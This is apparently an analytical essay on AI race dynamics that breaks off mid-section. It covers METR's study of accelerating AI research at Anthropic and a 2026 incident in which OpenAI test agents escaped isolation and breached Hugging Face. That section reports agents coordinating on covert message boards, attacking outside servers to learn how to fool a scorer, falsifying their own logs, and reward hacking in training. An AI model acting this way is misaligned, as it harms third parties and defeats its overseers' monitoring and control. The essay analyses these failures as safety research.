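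Competition can explain why Anthropic won't promise an indefinite pause, but not why it needed to drop even a short one, since it managed a six-week pause in November without ruin. It could have replaced the old promise with a commitment to a fixed delay of a few months after crossing a threshold. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and replies that it only sometimes does so. Without a rule, outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will make such a sacrifice.

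Anthropic has since made one small new promise, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Michael Sellitto, one of Anthropic's policy heads, wants laws that bind every company to measures of this kind, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Amodei may want to start with a short wait and lengthen it later. If not, the difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of how much extra delay Anthropic thinks it can't take on alone.

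## How fast AI is speeding up AI research: METR's study of Anthropic

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for runaway research depends on how fast its models are improving, and outsiders can't measure that speed from the models it sells. Between August and October 2026, the company let METR examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason. Cotra considers this the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face.

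### Why the pace matters

Most of what could make AI safer takes calendar time. Christiano thinks companies may need six to 12 months to fix their security, and a legislature can easily take two years to pass a law. If AI improves twice as fast, it will make what used to be four years of progress before that law passes.

Faster AI research also leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. If companies make a year's progress in six months and safety researchers learn no faster, the hazard falls only to 60%.

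Progress could also speed itself up through *recursive self-improvement*, the process I. J. Good described, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. METR worries that extreme and risky capabilities could then appear suddenly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar warning in September and called on companies to slow down voluntarily.

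Companies partly set the pace, since they decide how much computing power to put into research and whether their researchers may use a new model as soon as it works.

### What METR saw and measured

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and its own analyses of the speed-up. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but could not discuss particularly sensitive topics with them. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data for the same reason.

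The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines results from many tests into one score, so researchers can compare models of different generations even though old models fail nearly all the hard tests and new ones pass nearly all the easy ones. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

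| Estimate | Increase in pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, with other choices of method | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times | None reported |

A 1.9-fold speed-up means Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The confidence interval allows for chance variation within one method of analysis, but when METR varied the method, the lowest estimate was 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up. The figure in the first row is a judgement that most of the METR staff on the project share, though they disagreed among themselves. It also draws on evidence they couldn't publish.

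Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case their scores are the misleading ones. Which explanation is right matters because an increase of 1.4 times falls well short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy.

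The result also depends on models that the public can't use. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the increase at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the released models alone fit a less worrying account, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

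### Whether bigger training runs explain it

More computing power could explain the speedup instead, but only if Anthropic's use of it grew at a faster rate than before. A company that triples its computing power every year gets better models every year, but the pace of improvement stays the same.

The developer used as an example in the discussion of Anthropic's threshold triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. To double its pace, it would need an 81-fold gain in a year. If its algorithms kept improving at the old rate, its computing power would have to grow 27-fold that year instead of threefold. METR had Anthropic's figures for the computing power used in training, and it is confident that faster growth in that computing power did not cause the acceleration.

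Outsiders could not have established this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, published by Forecasting AI Futures, examined the jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview but found no reliable estimates of the computing power behind recent models. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new and larger class of model, so the jump might have been temporary. For readers who trust METR, its access largely resolves that concern.

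With training runs ruled out, METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and guesses the share is about 80%. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and only slightly by working alone. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot see how METR reached the 80% figure.

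### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. Her calculation has three steps.

The first separates algorithms from computing power. Researchers improve algorithms, but they don't speed up the growth of computing power. If the developer in the example keeps tripling its computing power and still achieves an 81-fold gain, its algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The figure of three assumes that algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally. If algorithms contributed two thirds of the progress, the figure would be 2.5. Cotra accepts 2.5 to 3 as reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

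The second step separates researchers from their experiments. People have to test their ideas, which takes computing power too. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

progress in algorithms = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the company's experiments get no extra computing power beyond the old trend, progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it requires four times as much labour and tripling it requires nine times as much. In that case, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by about four to nine.

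The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies hired people at a fairly steady rate, and the extra staff made up for the growing difficulty. Once the pace of progress doubles, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the company doesn't hire any faster. AI then has to contribute more each month to maintain that pace. Since this has already gone on for several months, Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

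To explain tenfold labour, Cotra asks us to imagine that researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside the company, and can think, read and type for all of them. Giving every researcher nine new colleagues wouldn't be equivalent, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring, however many people it took on.

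Her estimate is very sensitive to METR's. With equal contributions at both steps, and before allowing for harder ideas, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would require about 2.6 times as much labour, while a speed-up of three times would require 25 times as much. METR would not be surprised by either speed-up.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's employees gave a similar answer. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about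 the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Anthropic also measured an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but its *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

Before METR's study, Ryan Greenblatt thought even a fourfold productivity gain was very unlikely. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe in such a gain. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

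### The objection from experiments

Cotra's weakest assumption may be that experiments got no extra computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, because they would otherwise have more ideas than they could test.

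Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which labour counts for slightly more than experiments, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. If a company doubles both, its progress doubles. A speed-up of two to three times in algorithms then needs only two to three times as much labour, compared with Cotra's four to nine times. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Splitting METR's 80% by the two exponents gives a similar answer, since 55% of 80% is 44%.

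Tadepalli's result depends on Anthropic having expanded its experiments about as fast as AI sped up its staff. If it didn't, Cotra's version is closer to the truth. The pace is the same either way, but the remedy differs. A government can't easily limit how useful an AI assistant is to a researcher, but it can limit the number of chips a company uses for research, and Tadepalli thinks his argument favours such limits.

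### If the speed-up feeds on itself

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She calls it naive because it assumes that the present trend continues and that the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the work that produces better AI.

Compounding can lead to such a short forecast. Suppose a company makes as much progress in one year as used to take two, and its pace doubles after each step of that size. The next three steps then take six months, three months and six weeks. All the steps together take less than two years, however many there are.

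Now suppose that each doubling of the pace needs twice as much progress as the one before. The company is also working twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes a year. Its pace still grows alarmingly quickly, but it never becomes infinite. The two cases start from the same measurement and differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find. METR's comparison of one period with another can't show which case is closer to the truth.

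METR found no significant obstacles in algorithms, data or computing power that are likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles.

Computing power for experiments seems the most likely limit on the speed-up. Cotra's formula predicts only a tenfold increase in progress from a hundredfold increase in labour with the same machines. Even that may be too high, since the formula assumes that faster thinking can replace experiments without limit. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. More machines would help, but someone has to make the chips and pay for them. An acceleration that depends on new data centres would be slower, and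 governments could anticipate it.

### Smaller increases elsewhere

OpenAI published its own study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, the company's frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figure for the frontier since late 2024 as 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher.

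But the two periods overlap, so comparing their averages understates any acceleration. If OpenAI's period makes up about half of Epoch AI's, and the two indexes are comparable, the earlier half must have averaged 11.6 points a year for the whole to average 14. The later rate would then be about 1.4 times the earlier one, the same as METR's figure with other companies' models included. This estimate is too rough to confirm METR's figure, but it suggests that OpenAI's result conflicts less with METR's than it first appears.

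In October, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that some of this gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. More research activity also doesn't by itself establish faster progress, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

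In one of its surveys, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as a full team without them, the agents multiply its output by about 1.7, which is far below ten. OpenAI's staff may have had weaker models than Anthropic's, and people are no better at answering hypothetical questions than at estimating their own productivity. Still, someone who believed AI did nine tenths of the work would presumably give up more than 40% of the team to keep it.

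The agents' contribution was also uneven. They succeeded in 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve models. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

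METR also studied public records from long-running contests such as nanoGPT, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had helped with some entries, but as of August 2026 METR found no appreciable acceleration in algorithmic progress. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results, however, had clearly sped up. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle". Perhaps the contests attract much less computing power than a company uses for its own research, or perhaps small models have few easy improvements left.

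METR also lists reasons why its estimate for Anthropic could be too high. AECI measures performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing a program that runs. Companies can train models more easily on those tasks, so a model's score could rise quickly while the model improves much less at, say, judging which of two research plans is better. METR is less certain how far the speed-up extends to broader, vaguer tasks.

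The old pace may also have been unusually slow. If the index rose by 10 points a year before and rises by 19 now, the pace has increased 1.9 times. But if Anthropic's normal rate was 13 points a year, the underlying increase is only about 1.5 times. Epoch AI had already found in April that three of four measures of AI progress showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models first appeared in late 2024, during METR's earlier period, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration a year later.

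On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it thinks AECI has at times understated how fast AI's effects on the real world were growing. On balance, some acceleration seems likely because several separate measures show it, but the evidence for a doubling comes mainly from the work at one company.

### Whether safety research speeds up as well

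Faster research would be less worrying if it also produced safety techniques faster, as AI companies themselves argue. OpenAI described its plans for an automated researcher in a September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and wants that system to advance alignment as well as AI in general by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. In Gan's model, if safety researchers also worked twice as fast, they would learn as much in six months as they now do in a year, and the hazard would fall to 36%, as before.

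AI may help safety research less than it helps capabilities research, because safety is harder to check. If an AI agent proposes a better training algorithm, researchers can see from the next test score whether it works. If it proposes a way to make models honest, a good score could mean that the model is honest, or that it has learned to recognize tests, as Aguirre's intelligent psychopath would. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this worry. Its agents succeeded in only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models, and safety researchers need such environments to run their tests. Researchers who work on safety monitoring said that every idea they named had come from people.

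The balance also depends on what companies choose to work on. OpenAI's documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase among its research categories. The company credits new hires and existing staff who moved to safety work, and links the growth partly to the Hugging Face attack in July. Managers could have made these staffing changes without AI agents, and they could reverse them if a rival pulled ahead.

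Even if AI sped up safety research as much as other AI research, courts, legislatures and voters would not speed up. Companies would have better safety techniques sooner, but governments would have less time to require their use.

### What Anthropic kept secret

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on it, and METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

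Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons exist because Anthropic has rivals. A sole developer could publish what drives its speed-up without helping anyone overtake it. Competition therefore makes AI progress harder to monitor as well as faster. The concern about giving others a roadmap is also sound on safety grounds, because even a company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to slow down would have reason to withhold those details.

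Rivals may not need the details, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a shared pace if each soon notices when another exceeds it, which requires knowing how fast a rival is going but not how it does it. METR published Anthropic's approximate speed, including progress on models that nobody outside had seen, a week after its access ended. But a rival has to believe the number without seeing the evidence, and might respond to news of a doubled pace by speeding up itself.

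Anthropic's own publications show why an outside check is worth having. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

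METR could make this comparison only because Anthropic invited it to. Anthropic also decided which data were too sensitive to share. No other company has published an assessment based on comparable access. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories track and disclose signs of recursive self-improvement, but it produced its November figures itself. A company whose numbers looked worse could decline to invite an outside evaluator.

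METR may also be reluctant to offend the companies it depends on. It says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens for using their models. Anthropic supplied free tokens for this study too, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The access probably gives METR more reason to avoid offending Anthropic than the tokens do, because METR can't repeat the study next year unless Anthropic agrees.

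There is little sign that this made METR lenient. Its May review found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR published its disagreement about the July models on the same day as this assessment. Bias could also lead to overstating the acceleration. An organisation that studies dangerous AI gets more attention when it finds some, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to investors who might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. However, METR's staff began the project expecting no substantial acceleration.

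Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions. He wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Elected officials could then examine the evidence without publishing it and without the company's permission.

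## When test agents attacked Hugging Face: technology or setting?

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test, and OpenAI did not realise for more than a week. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running more agent work in a day than one person could closely supervise. The reports on the attack are detailed enough to separate the causes in the models from those in how OpenAI ran the test.

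### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden code. Companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it, so OpenAI switched off the safeguards that make its public models refuse this kind of work. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

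OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

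OpenAI later reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
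| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board. They let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and start repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
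| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation there |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

On 17 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It discovered that the attackers were its own test agents only because they had gone on to attack OpenAI as well. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While cleaning up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so while responding to its own break-in, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI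 accidental attack against*.

Hugging Face bore much of the cost, because it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The leading commercial models refused to analyse records of the attack, because their safeguards, which the attacking agents lacked, could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines instead.

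### What the agents were after

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face came to a similar view in the timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

METR found that within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But the instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the code. METR also found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and received full marks without the attack.

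METR's account is better evidence of motive than the earlier ones because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Its main weakness is that METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to go through most of the transcripts, which were too long for people to read. METR cannot rule out that these copies misled it. Some agents gave other reasons for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

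In the transcripts, agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised or unethical, and most of them joined anyway. This makes it hard to believe Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made soon after the attack, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm outside systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

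The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts with false entries, though all of these were small trials. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people, which fits Christiano's remark that they did not treat people as obstacles.

### Sorting the causes

In this table, "established" means records of the incident show it, and "inferred" means someone reasoned from those records to a cause.

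| In the systems | In the setting |
|---|---|
| Agents tried to pass by means that the instructions ruled out (established) | OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in public products (established) |
| They rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible (established) | Many tasks may have been impossible, and some agents could work on them for days (established) |
| They adopted goals and orders from other agents (established) | Isolation relied on a shared service with flaws that nobody knew about (established) |
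| Training had rewarded similar cheating (established), which made cheating more likely here (inferred) | OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not cover this test (established), and would have prevented the attack (inferred) |
| Training in teamwork spread to agents that were supposed to work alone (inferred) | Staff saw warnings but let tests continue or resume (established), because they were in a hurry (conjecture) |

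The training explanation is that reinforcement learning had taught the model proxy gaming. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. It had briefly considered whether this was allowed, and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

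OpenAI says only that these rewards "may have contributed" to the attack. To show that they did, someone would have to train a similar model without the rewards and give it the same test. None of the reports describes such an experiment, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

A drive to score well doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, even though this could end their chance of passing. Many had little to lose, since they had almost run out of time or expected the scorer to fail them anyway, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. But an agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to help. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training its models to divide up shared tasks. That is plausible, and a researcher suggested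 the same idea to METR, but it is also untested.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. We can't infer from this what a typical agent would do, because most agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How strong the evidence about the setting is

There is good evidence that the choice of tasks mattered. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents with solvable tasks mostly just worked on them. The unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

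The missing safeguards are the only cause in the table that OpenAI has tested experimentally. After the attack, it measured how often a model taking ExploitGym tried to compromise the systems around it. With the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model tried this less than a hundredth as often in some comparisons. The results are preliminary, and a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven. Even that few could matter, because one agent had started the main message board and another found the first way into Hugging Face.

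OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system it had in July may not have done so, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. And an alert does not stop a test by itself; staff received one on 27 June, traced it to the message board, and decided that the test could continue.

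This was partly a problem of responsibility. A team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed or understand what it meant. They treated the episode as a security breach, repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof, so staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

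Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators worked at the company's invitation, and their agreement excluded its safeguards and its response to the warnings from the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, so the missed warnings are probably real, but OpenAI may have left out others.

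The conjecture about hurry matters most for the argument that competition makes AI dangerous. Tests resumed two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, which looks hasty in retrospect. OpenAI says the controls it added after the attack came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", so a company in a race had a reason to put them off. But none of the reports shows that anyone skipped a precaution because of a rival, and a public laboratory without competitors could have made the same mistakes.

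### Accidents that nobody intends

Hendrycks and colleagues described this kind of failure in 2023 as organisational risk. In a complex system, many small decisions can combine to cause an accident, even if nobody is malicious or under pressure from rivals. They pointed to the Challenger space shuttle explosion and the Chernobyl meltdown, and warned that AI developers were worse placed than rocket or reactor engineers, who at least understood the physics of what they had built.

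Most of OpenAI's decisions were defensible on their own, but the combination made the attack possible. You can't measure the most a model can do while its safeguards hold it back, and testers often include tasks too hard for current models so that the test stays useful. Agents also need some way to install software.

The usual remedy is several layers of protection, each covering gaps in the others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. In most industries they line up by bad luck, and the parts that fail, like the seals on Challenger, do so without intent. OpenAI's agents, however, spent days searching for holes and told one another when they found one. Protection against such agents therefore has to be much better than protection against chance, which is a reason to think organisational risk is greater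 with AI than with other technologies.

Blame for the attack is also hard to divide between the models' cheating and the poor isolation, because improving either could have prevented it. The isolation would have done no harm if the models had reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped, and the cheating would have been only an oddity in OpenAI's test results if the isolation had held. As with the two causes of racing in Gan's model, the share of blame each receives depends on which one we imagine removing first.

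Some causes belong in both columns. OpenAI chose to train the research model for persistence and teamwork. The company says that the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every practice task can be solved as intended, and broken tasks gave models chances to learn to cheat. Smaller or slower runs would presumably have left more time to check the tasks. But even the most careful laboratory would face a technical problem, because no one yet knows how to train a model to persist without any risk that it will persist in the wrong things.

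### Other companies' agents

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before Anthropic disclosed it. Axios reports that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

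These cases make it harder to blame one company's carelessness. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of AI misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR also says that other companies' agents have built improvised message boards, which suggests that this behaviour isn't peculiar to OpenAI's training.

The cases differ in how much the models had to overcome. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out by finding software flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. A checklist might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but would have been much less likely to prevent OpenAI's.

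The series of disclosures also does not prove that such incidents are becoming more frequent. After July, every AI company had a strong reason to search its old records, and Anthropic's earliest incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Ordinary errors or early warnings

OpenAI published both interpretations on the same day. Its technical report called the attack "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, while the accompanying post called the attack a "warning shot" for the world.

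Those who blame the attack on ordinary errors can point out that tests exist to reveal problems before a product reaches the public. OpenAI learned how its models behave without safeguards, Hugging Face contained the damage within days, and both companies could fix much of what had gone wrong. OpenAI also had to interrupt valuable research afterwards, which gives it a reason to be more careful.

However, a test failure should stay inside the laboratory, and this one reached another company's servers. The combination of causes was also less rare than "outlier" suggests. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, during training tasks unrelated to hacking. In July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and erased the messages, but agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. In late September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another agent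 got around internet restrictions during training.

The number of agents is another reason to expect repeats. If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Safeguards that make each agent 100 times less likely to escape would reduce this to about 1%. But OpenAI's researchers each ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. If the number of agents kept growing at that rate and nothing else changed, the chance would return to 63% in less than ten months.

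There is weaker evidence that the next failures will be larger. Most of these agents were trying to pass a test and did not try to stay in Hugging Face's systems for any other purpose. A worse outcome would require a more harmful goal, a more important target or a slower response. Forlini mentions a bank or a hospital as possible targets, and an agent could attack either without a more harmful goal if its search for a high score led it there.

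OpenAI's main technical remedy is to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. If this works, agents should try to break out less often, even when their tasks are impossible and their safeguards are off. If they try just as often and OpenAI only catches more of the attempts, safety will depend on monitors that have to improve as fast as the models do.

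## The rivalry between the United States and China

OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, so a court there could make OpenAI pay for the damage, and Congress could pass a law to prevent a repeat. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, no court or legislature would have had authority over both sides. Gan's three companies are much safer under a common rule. A government can impose such a rule on companies within its borders, but nobody can impose one on the US and China.

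Governments also have more to fear from a rival's lead than companies do, because the rival might use it to build weapons. When one country arms itself for protection, others feel less safe and arm themselves too, a pattern that scholars of international relations call a *security dilemma*. Any agreement like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on verifying restraint, which secrecy makes hard. METR needed eleven weeks of access to estimate the pace of one company that had invited it in, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors such access.

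### Three dangers

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the US to three dangers: it could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI that wins.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the US. Supporters of a race also fear that the US could lose, and conclude that it should go faster. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet seem to be racing, and that faster American development might push it to start.

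A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster automation of weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some might let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, is a precedent. Governments also can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. And one country might fear that its rival's AI was about to find its missile submarines, which it relies on to retaliate after an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI searching for submarines, but a government that wrongly feared for its submarines might still attack first.

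Racing to build AI first could lead people to lose control of it, because safe systems take longer to build than unsafe ones. A country determined to be first has less time for alignment research and more reason to keep its findings secret. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. More competitors also mean more chances for a mistake. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two developers and 41% with five.

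The dangers of war and of losing to the other country come almost entirely from the rivalry, and would exist even if every AI system obeyed its owner. The danger of losing control also depends on alignment being hard. If alignment turned out to be easy, even hurried developers would probably get it right.

### Attacking a rival before it wins

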